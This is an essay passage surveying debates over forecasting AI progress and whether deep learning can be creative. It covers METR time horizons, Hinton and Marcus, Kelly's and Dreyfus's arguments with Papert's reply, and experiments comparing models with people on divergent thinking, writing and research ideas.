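Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, so a program can check responses. METR's original tasks were also scored automatically. Automatic scoring makes measurement easy and fair, but it affects which tasks get into a benchmark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that it tends to "reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments".

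Checkable answers also help produce the progress that the benchmarks measure. In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, a model writes many attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This cycle can run millions of times without a person involved. No such program exists for a symphony. A company can train a model on people's ratings of music, but ratings are slow to collect and people disagree. For open-ended work, researchers therefore lack the simplest way to improve models and to track the improvement.

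Recent tests suggest that it makes a large difference whether a task requires judgement. METR included tasks that do in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

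Even in programming, METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to check such forecasts, and finds that models there complete much shorter tasks than the extrapolated trends imply and that the gap is growing. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* notes that AI is "still quite a bad long-form writer", although it went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematics problems over the same 30 months.

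Trends in one field still carry some information about others. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains beyond software, though with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But in an example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a reader of the 2013 speech recognition results could not have guessed that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Similarly, rising mathematics scores somewhat raise the odds of progress in music but don't indicate when it would come.

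### Hinton on radiologists and Marcus on the wall

Two well-known judgements about deep learning were wrong in opposite directions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Six years later the psychologist Gary Marcus quoted this in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) and observed that no radiologist had been replaced.

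Hinton based his prediction on a real trend, as neural networks had been getting rapidly better at classifying images since 2012. His mistake, which is close to the error Mitchell describes, was to generalise from that narrow skill to a whole occupation. Radiologists also use a patient's history, talk to other doctors and recognise when a mark on an image is only dirt. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

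Marcus's own essay was no better as a forecast. He argued that the scaling laws were only observations that might not hold, that predicting words was not the same as comprehension, and that deep learning might already be near "a point of diminishing returns". He gave good examples. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had added a little grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. In a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program that manipulated symbols beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

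A year after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4. By late 2026, models built on neural networks had settled open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with deep learning hitting a wall in 2022. Marcus accurately described the failures of existing models but treated them as signs of a limit on the method, much as Lighthill had done with handwriting.

In May 2026, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that his essay had been about the limits of "pure scaling". He credits many of the recent gains to symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify answers, and counts this as support for the hybrid of neural networks and symbols he has long recommended. He is unimpressed by METR's graph because it covers only software and because he considers a 50 percent success rate a low bar. The success rate does matter, since the version of Anthropic's Mythos with a horizon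 of at least 16 hours at 50 percent had a horizon of only about 3 hours at 80 percent. However, METR points out that both horizons have been growing at a similar pace.

The OpenAI figures give Marcus some support. Loss did level off between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the company made progress by other means. But one of the most important of these, reinforcement learning, adjusts the connection strengths of the same kind of network, so it is part of deep learning rather than an alternative to it. Pretraining also resumed its progress afterwards. Beyond scaling, his essay predicted that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. Today's models are not yet reliable enough to show whether that is wrong.

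### Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm

The dispute with Marcus depends partly on what counts as deep learning. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and learn through reinforcement which chains lead to success. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, called the move to these models a paradigm shift, because companies were making it as larger pretraining runs seemed to bring less improvement. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same change, noting that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training as its predecessor and that OpenAI quietly retired it while reasoning models took over.

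In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer chains of thought well. He expected extra compute to bring less progress than people had thought. Progress then sped up, but this doesn't quite refute him, because METR traced the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research rather than to faster growth in compute. Still, the acceleration shows that even a sound argument about one source of progress may be little help in predicting total progress.

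Reasoning models mostly continue the old paradigm in their methods. They use the same kind of network and adjust it by the same small corrections, and AlphaGo was already combining neural networks with reinforcement learning in 2016. Pachocki regards the later training as drawing out abilities that pretraining already created. The standard problems did change, from predicting text to solving tasks with checkable answers. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only in budget, and suspect that benchmark curves can't answer the question.

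The argument from failed paradigms depends partly on what counts as deep learning. If the term covers every successful method that uses a neural network, the claim that deep learning will succeed becomes very hard to refute. If reasoning models are instead a new paradigm, pretraining alone is another approach that fell short. But its successor arrived within about two years, rather than the decades that separated the perceptron from AlexNet, and used nearly everything developed for pretraining.

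It would also mean that a trend can survive a change of paradigm. Suppose someone in March 2023 knew nothing about reasoning models and simply extended GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes, doubling it every seven months. They would have expected about two hours by February 2026:

4 minutes × 2^(35/7) = 128 minutes

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 5 hours. The forecast would have been too low, but much closer than a forecast of no progress, and it didn't require describing how models would improve. This counts against Kelly's view that talk about undescribed future AI can only be mythmaking. The forecast worked because METR could give the same kind of task to models built in different ways, and nobody has a comparable series of measurements for novels or symphonies.

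## Arguments that deep learning cannot be creative

No trend measures progress towards a great symphony, but deep learning might still be unable in principle to produce one. The philosopher Sean Kelly argues that nobody can properly take an algorithm's output as the expression of a vision. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus argued that a digital computer cannot deal with information whose meaning depends on its context. If either argument is sound, it holds regardless of benchmark results.

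### Kelly's argument step by step

Kelly's essay in MIT Technology Review discusses music, games and mathematics in turn. Its main argument is roughly this:

1. A new idea counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good.
2. The highest kind of creativity changes the standards by which a community judges what is good.
3. Success in games is no sign of this ability, because the rules of a game fix what counts as success.
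4. In art, people accept new standards when they can see in the work a vision of what the world should be.
5. An algorithm is not a moral agent, so people who know that an algorithm produced a work cannot accept it as the expression of such a vision.
6. Therefore no machine that only runs algorithms can have the highest kind of creativity.

Step 1 is open to counterexamples. Suppose a mathematician dies leaving an ingenious proof that nobody ever reads. The proof was not creative by Kelly's rule, which seems wrong. Acceptance can also take generations, so under this rule the absence of a machine Schoenberg in 2026 is weak evidence that machines cannot be that creative.

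Step 3 is reasonable, but it only removes some evidence for creative machines and adds none against them.

Steps 2 and 4 raise the question of whether a community could adopt a standard that a machine had proposed. In a near example, Kelly reports that experts learned from AlphaGo that opening moves they had thought bad could lead to victory. They changed their idea of a good opening, but only because they still agreed that the aim was to win. Music has no such aim. Still, a program could write pieces in an unfamiliar style, listeners could slowly learn to enjoy them, and composers could start writing in the same way. Kelly could answer that the listeners and composers had supplied the vision themselves. Olivier Messiaen based a lot of his music on birdsong, and he gets the credit for it, not the birds. That answer is less convincing if the program also wrote the essays that persuaded people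 to accept the new style.

Kelly's remarks on physics suggest that persuasion matters a great deal. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré wrote down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, but Einstein gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could convey it. A machine as creative as Einstein would have to persuade physicists at least as well as he did. Kelly says that if one ever did, we would have to treat it as we treat a human being. People could observe whether a machine had persuaded physicists, whereas step 5 rules out a creative algorithm in advance.

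Kelly also concedes that people may one day regard machines as creative, but says they would then have denigrated themselves. So for him a community's acceptance is not enough after all. The community must also be right to accept the work, and according to step 5 it never could be.

### Whether an algorithm can be an agent

Step 5 does not depend on the history of failed paradigms. It excludes Logic Theorist, today's language models and every future program for the same reason, and would do so even if every paradigm had achieved what its proponents promised. No improvement in performance could therefore count against it.

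This does not make step 5 false, but step 5 does not help predict what music machines will write or how many people will love it. Similarly, the definition of a forgery makes even a perfect copy of a banknote a forgery, but it does not help predict how good printers will become.

Kelly supports the step with the example of a monkey that accidentally types out *Othello* and is not a great playwright. On a keyboard with 30 keys, a monkey would need about 22 billion attempts on average to type just the seven letters of the title:

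30^7 = 21,870,000,000

A monkey that typed a competent scene by chance would almost certainly type gibberish on its next attempt. A language model that writes a competent scene can write another on request, so its success is not an accident in the same sense. Kelly groups arbitrary acts with algorithms, but the monkey example only counts against arbitrary acts.

Kelly's objection to algorithms depends on rejecting computationalism, the view that to have a human mind is just to have a brain that follows certain algorithms. If computationalism is true, Schoenberg's brain also ran algorithms, and step 5 would exclude him along with the machines. Kelly can fairly say that Kurzweil assumes computationalism without proving it. But the essay does not prove computationalism false, and Kelly needs it to be false to answer the question about creative machines with a flat "No."

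### The dilemma about mathematical proofs

Kelly also argues against the claim that machines will massively surpass people in mathematics. Suppose a machine produces a purported proof of a very important theorem. If experts can understand it, the machine may count as a creative mathematician, but it has not massively surpassed people. If even the best mathematicians cannot understand it, Kelly says, it is not a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

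The first half of the dilemma rests on a confusion between how hard a proof is to find and how hard it is to follow. Most people need a while to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but only a minute to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap grows enormously with longer numbers, and proofs are often similar. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years, but specialists needed only months to check Andrew Wiles's corrected proof. A machine that found a hundred such proofs a year would far surpass every human mathematician, even if people could follow all of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI in November 2026 is a test of the dilemma.

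The second half treats understanding as all or nothing. Kelly cites the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who argued that mathematicians who cannot verify a computer's proof are merely trusting a calculation that may contain errors. A machine-checked proof reduces that worry because people can inspect the fairly small program that checks each step. They can then have good reason to believe a theorem even if nobody reads all the steps or understands why it is true.

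Kelly objects that this reduces mathematics to "a single bit of information: yes or no". That would be a loss, but a machine that correctly answered many questions people could not settle would still surpass them in an important way. Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of Kelly's own examples of genius, left notebooks with thousands of results, most without proofs, and other mathematicians spent decades working out why they were true.

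Kelly makes a better point in the same passage that does not depend on the dilemma. He distinguishes mathematicians who settle old questions from those who reshape the subject, such as Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck. If other mathematicians took up a machine's concepts and methods for their own work, that would be evidence that the machine belonged in the second group.

### Whether creativity requires an agent

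Kelly asks how people can interpret a work, while other philosophers ask about its maker. Berys Gaut denies that a lucky paint spill is creative. He also holds that only agents can be creative, which rules out a tree, however elegant its canopy. Several other philosophers agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though many theorists of creativity do not mention agency.

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that a creative thing must come from the right kind of process. Pearson and colleagues report that Paul and Stokes consider it nonsense to call a sunset creative. Paul and Stokes also point out that "creative" is a term of praise, and that people do not deserve praise for things they are not responsible for.

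*Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (Stokes and Paul) traces doubts about creative computers back to Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her objection fits programs with handwritten rules much better than it fits neural networks. Engineers know how to train a network to translate sentences, but nobody knows how to write out the instructions that the trained network follows.

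The agency view does not depend on Lovelace's objection, since a program could produce things that nobody foresaw and still not be responsible for them. In this debate, "agent" usually means something that acts on goals it consciously represents and desires, but Pearson and colleagues use the word for any system directed at a goal. AI systems that plan and carry out tasks are agents in this broad sense, but no poem or proof they produce could show that they are agents in the narrow sense.

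The agency view does not predict that machines will produce poor work either. In *There's no such thing as AI art*, Matravers holds that a painting made without intention is not art, because an AI, unlike an artist, risks nothing with each decision. Yet he expects that if a fairly expert group compared real works by Agatha Christie, Vivaldi and Titian with AI imitations, the imitations would do as well as the originals.

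Boden, by contrast, classifies creativity by how ideas arise and does not include conscious intention in the definition. In 2014 she called computers' creativity "apparent", but by 2018 she was willing to attribute creativity to evolution. In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner also use examples from evolution to argue that creativity does not require the kind of agency that deserves praise or blame.

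Pearson and colleagues searched a large collection of books and found that the phrase "creative AI" had become much more common since about 2017. They admit that some of these books may deny that AI is creative, so the trend shows little about what people believe. It does count slightly against the claim that calling a machine creative sounds like nonsense. Gaut's other conditions may be easier for AI to meet. Helliwell's *Can AI create with flair* examines the condition Gaut calls flair, and computationalphilosopher's summary in *AI Creativity* concludes that AI can have it.

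On the agency view, deep learning cannot be creative unless it produces an agent. Whether it can produce one is a separate question.

### Dreyfus's case against digital computers

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, made a claim that performance could refute. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US government, had hired him to assess the AI of the time. He argued that people process information in three ways that no digital computer can:

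- **Fringe consciousness.** People remain vaguely aware of countless facts without examining each of them. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horses' age and past performance, but can also notice that a jockey has just quarrelled with a horse's owner. A computer would have to check an endless list of such facts or leave some out.
- **Telling the essential from the accidental.** People can see which parts of a messy problem matter. A program needs a rule for this, then another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end.
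- **Tolerance of ambiguity.** The meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the others. A computer must settle every word before it can settle any, so it goes round in a circle.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas. The last column shows what digital computers have done since.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-for-word translation | Programmable | Already working in 1965 |
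| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable | Perfect play in both games |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Victories over champions, proofs of open problems |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation in context, recognition of varied patterns | Out of reach | Useful translation and image recognition |

He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that major advances in the last two areas would need an entirely different kind of computer, the only known example being the human brain. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes encouraged them to keep trying to turn lead into gold. But he also noted that physicists eventually made gold from lead by working at the level of the atomic nucleus, so in his own comparison, people reached the goal by a new method after an old one had failed.

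### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who was about to publish *Perceptrons* with Marvin Minsky, wrote a furious reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to conclude that no procedure can do something because one cannot imagine such a procedure oneself. The circle of meanings was his best example. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve

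x + y = 101

x − y = 99

because finding x requires knowing y, and finding y requires knowing x. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A computer can work out several things together even when each depends on the others.

Papert also thought that Dreyfus compared computers with imaginary people. A machine that ignored the jockey's quarrel would sometimes lose a bet that a person might have won, but so would most people. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade, without asking what a computer a million times larger could do.

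Dreyfus was careless with numbers. He wrote that a draughts program could examine all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. With only five legal moves in each position, there would be about 95 trillion lines of play, and a computer examining a million a second would need three years to choose one move.

Papert arranged a chess game in which a program by Richard Greenblatt beat Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. Papert replied that the statement had little point unless Dreyfus meant it to suggest what later programs could do.

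Papert was right that the failure of one program does not show that all will fail, and that size would matter. His own expectations were less accurate. He denied that AI was stagnating, although machines took decades to do much of what its founders had promised. He also called it romantic to expect intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organise themselves. Deep learning starts with random connection strengths and adjusts them by training, which is closer to that idea than to the carefully designed programs he favoured.

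Dreyfus was right that people could not write down enough rules to capture everyday understanding. He also quoted with approval Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes neural networks fairly well, but they run on the digital computers that Dreyfus had ruled out.

### Why the objection to rules does not carry over

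*Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) explains the objection with the word "hot", which can mean spicy or at a high temperature. A programmer can add a rule that chooses "spicy" when the text is about food. But a text about Mexican food may also mention a hot plate, so the rule needs an exception, and that exception needs further exceptions.

A language model does not look for the right rule. It changes the numbers that represent each word according to the words around it. Suppose, to simplify, that each word has two numbers, one for temperature and one for spiciness, and that the network averages the numbers for "hot" with those of the next word:

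| Phrase | Numbers for "hot" | Numbers for the next word | New numbers for "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot curry | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| hot oven | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) |

A real model represents each word with thousands of numbers, learns how much weight to give other words, and repeats the process through many layers. The computer still follows exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody has to write a rule about curry. The words all influence one another at once, much as in Papert's equations.

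According to Brey, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks fitted his view of intelligence much better than symbolic AI did, but he still doubted that they would match people. A network has to determine which of its past experiences are relevant to a new situation. For example, it may have to infer that apples are edible outdoors if it has encountered them only indoors. Dreyfus thought this might take millions of units, a body, and something like a human childhood.

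Networks have since reached that size, and language models have learned much common sense from text without a body or a childhood. But they can still fail strangely on unfamiliar inputs, so how well they generalise remains uncertain. A body may also still be necessary for physical skills such as folding laundry. The argument about endless rules does not settle these doubts. They are about how far learning can go, which experiments can test.

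### Popper, Deutsch and the charge of mythmaking

Kelly's complaint about mythmaking resembles an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second step with a Stone Age conversation in which someone who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and thereby invents it.

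The argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not every forecast about what discoveries will make possible. A person in 1890 could reasonably expect flying machines without being able to design one. Popper himself allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

Like the charge of mythmaking, this argument counts against confident denials as much as confident promises. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", but within weeks Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

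A law that rules out every possible method could justify denying that deep learning can be creative, just as the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines. In his reply to Dreyfus, Papert similarly distinguished absolute barriers, which exist because no finite machine can do certain things, from barriers that come from a lack of theory, money or skilled people and can disappear. Kelly claims that algorithms cannot be agents, which would be an absolute barrier if true. The failures of earlier paradigms do not show that such a barrier exists.

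The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, applied a related view to AI in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for Aeon. He argued that a creative program must be possible, because a universal computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought nobody understood how creativity works, and that making existing programs more powerful would not produce it. He thought a single new idea might be enough, but that nobody could predict when it would come.

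Deutsch assumed that people must understand creativity before they can build it. Deep learning is a reason to doubt this, since engineers have trained networks to translate and prove theorems without first understanding how the networks would do it. Creativity may be different. But a firm claim that training will never produce it is also a prediction about future knowledge, so Popper's argument against such predictions applies to it too.

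### The argument from the brain

Deutsch thinks creative machines are possible because human brains are creative physical objects, which shows that physics permits creative intelligence. His argument is a version of an older reply to sceptics, and Dreyfus and Kelly both accept much of it. Dreyfus called the brain an information processing device that produces intelligent behaviour. Kelly grants that an exact physical copy of a person would count as human, and jokes that human reproduction already makes such beings.

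Even if a digital computer could simulate a brain, it might not be creative. A simulated storm does not make anything wet, but a simulated calculator does add numbers. People who disagree about creative machines often disagree about whether creativity is more like the storm or the addition. If creativity means producing new and valuable ideas, it is like addition, because a simulation that produces such ideas is creative. If it requires conscious experience, the answer depends on whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

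The argument also does not show that deep learning is the right method. Dreyfus accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, but pointed out that nobody knew the equations for the brain and that solving them would take far too long. Today's networks avoid this difficulty because they are not detailed copies of a brain, but for the same reason the brain is only weak evidence of what they will achieve.

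Knowing that something is possible is not enough to predict when people will build it. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s. Estimates of when they will succeed depend on how their experiments are going.

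## Controlled tests of creative ability

Some experiments on creative ability compare models with people, and others test whether a model can find an idea missing from its training data. None directly measures whether a machine can change a community's standards. Such a change takes years and depends on many people, while the judges in an experiment apply the standards they already have. The experiments do measure abilities that would probably help a machine change those standards, such as producing unusual ideas, writing well and recognising which ideas are worth pursuing.

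### Divergent thinking

Psychologists use short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. For each of the first seven valid words, a program looks up a set of numbers that represents how writers use the word. The score is the average distance between the 21 possible pairs of words, multiplied by 100. "Cat" and "thimble" are farther apart than "cat" and "dog", which appear in similar sentences.

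*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth had a higher average still. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, its average score rose above the scores of 72 percent of the people.

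The comparison with the most creative people is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers picked those people by their scores on the same test. A very high score is partly luck, so the top tenth would probably do somewhat worse on a second attempt, whereas each model's score was already an average over many attempts. GPT-4 also dates from 2023.

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?* (Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta, 2025) tested 14 models on the same task and on another that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. On the second task the models beat the average person, but only 0.28 percent of their answers reached the level of the top tenth of people. The study found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months, a period in which models became much better at mathematics. This is some evidence that progress on problems with checkable answers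 does not automatically carry over to producing unusual ideas.

Naming unrelated nouns requires thinking of distant ideas, which is useful for what Boden calls combinational creativity. But the task measures only novelty. A list of seven unrelated nouns has no value to anyone, so a high-scoring list does not meet even the standard definition of creativity, which requires value as well as novelty.

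### Blind readings of poems and stories

In a blind reading, as in the listening tests of David Cope's program EMI, people judge works without knowing who or what made them. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than they would have by guessing. Few of them knew much about poetry, and ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, which may be why readers took them for human work.

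*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Twenty-eight experts and 131 ordinary readers compared short excerpts in pairs. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human writing 82.7 percent of the time. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing 62 percent of the time. The ordinary readers tended to prefer the AI's writing even without the extra training.

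The reversal is strong evidence that the experts' earlier dislike reflected how models normally write rather than a limit on what such networks can write. It is much weaker evidence about longer works, because a passage of a few hundred words needs no plot. The task also measured exploratory creativity, since each author had already created the style and the model needed that author's books to reproduce it well.

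In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) suggest why such studies disagree. They combined five collections of judgements, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Some readers, mostly non-experts, cared mainly about readability and rich language, while others, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its theme. Whether a model's story is preferred can therefore depend on who reads it, and reporting only an average preference hides this disagreement.

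### Research ideas before and after the work

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Forty-nine of them wrote research ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the humans' ideas. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible.

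The same three researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

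The study is unusually informative because random assignment prevented the better researchers from choosing the human ideas. The study also casts doubt on tests that measure only first impressions. The system that produced the ideas used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Both rounds measured exploratory creativity, since the reviewers judged whether an idea would make a good contribution to the existing field.

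A related skill is telling good ideas from bad ones, which AM could do only with the heuristics Lenat had given it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best model's score was at about the top of the range expected from chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

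TASTE does not require a model to produce new ideas, so it measures judgement rather than any of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Agreement with experts is also a questionable target for a machine that is supposed to change expert opinion. The experts who rejected Schoenberg's music, for example, agreed with one another. But a model's disagreement with experts would show better judgement only if the model were right about the proposals it preferred, and nobody has shown that.

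### How alike the outputs are

A model can give the same good metaphor to everyone who asks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests to chatbots and used some of them to test more than 70 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the requests. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

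Some similarity is inevitable because all answers to that request are about time, so a human comparison group is useful. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and many different models the same standard creativity tests. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in format.

Si and colleagues ran into the same problem. Of the 4,000 initial ideas their system generated on each research topic, only about 200 were not duplicates. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues (2024) was more encouraging. On 13 creative tasks, asking one model ten times produced as wide a variety of good ideas as asking eight to ten people. After that, matching each additional person took two more answers from the model.

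Similarity among many outputs does not show that any one of them is uncreative. It matters for the forecast because companies have trained most models on similar web text and then rewarded them for answers that most people like, and most people usually do not like a new style at first. However, the finding applies to current training methods, and the experiment with the 50 authors suggests that different training can move a model far from its usual style.

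### Hassabis's 1911 test

The models in all these experiments were trained on so much modern text that it is hard to know whether an idea that looks new was already in the training data. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a test that would avoid this problem. Researchers would train an AI system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Hassabis would regard success as proof of human-level AI. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) adds that he associates human-level AI with "true creativity", which includes forming the right questions as well as solving conjectures. AI systems have since settled famous open problems,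 but those problems were posed by people.

*AI Like It's 1930* (Bilder, 2025) had already suggested a wider version of the test. A model trained on text from before 1930 would try to help researchers recreate later scientific breakthroughs, inventions, or movements in art and music. The researchers could not use any later term or idea in their questions, since a well-chosen question can give away the answer.

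Such a test comes closer to transformational creativity than the others. General relativity dropped the assumption that space and time are a fixed background to events, which made possible explanations that Newton's theory did not allow.

### Is the leap to new axioms out of reach?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) predicts that today's language models would fail. He divides reasoning into deduction (applying a rule to a case, for example to calculate where a planet will be), induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He accepts that models are good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but argues that they lack the kind of abduction that produces new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory.

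Einstein had very little data to work from. Experiments had already confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a program that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. It might have added a planet, as the astronomers did, instead of rebuilding the theory of space and time.

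Einstein's key step came in 1907, when he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone experiencing them, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by imagining a physical sensation, and that a model trained on text has no such sensations. The proposed remedy is a world model, a program that simulates a physical environment where an AI can act and observe the results. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy still thinks language models can perform ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms.

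Zahavy also concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, which took Einstein eight years. In 1913 his friend Marcel Grossmann found a quantity very close to the right one, but the two men wrongly concluded that it did not agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks a current system could find and correct a mistake like that.

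This concession is a problem for the 1911 test. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete collection of physics up to 1911 would contain the step that Zahavy considers the bottleneck. A model that passed would have done brilliant work, but mostly of the kind that Zahavy already thinks possible. A test of the bottleneck step would need a cutoff between Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 and his insight of 1907.

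The argument about missing errors also doesn't apply very well to language models, which learn from books rather than from planetary positions. Zahavy allows that an AI could notice the contradiction between Newton's absolute time and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light. From such a contradiction, a researcher can learn that something is wrong even when every measurement looks fine. The claim that only a simulated body could supply the new axiom rests mainly on Einstein's recollections of how he thought. Those recollections are good evidence of how he reached the theory, but they do little to show that it couldn't be reached another way.

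Experiments support part of Zahavy's worry. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes how the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from the data, but when the researchers tried to recover Newton's law of gravity from it, they found a different wrong law for each planetary system. A network can therefore predict well without finding a simple general law, although this one was a specialised model that was not trained on physics texts.

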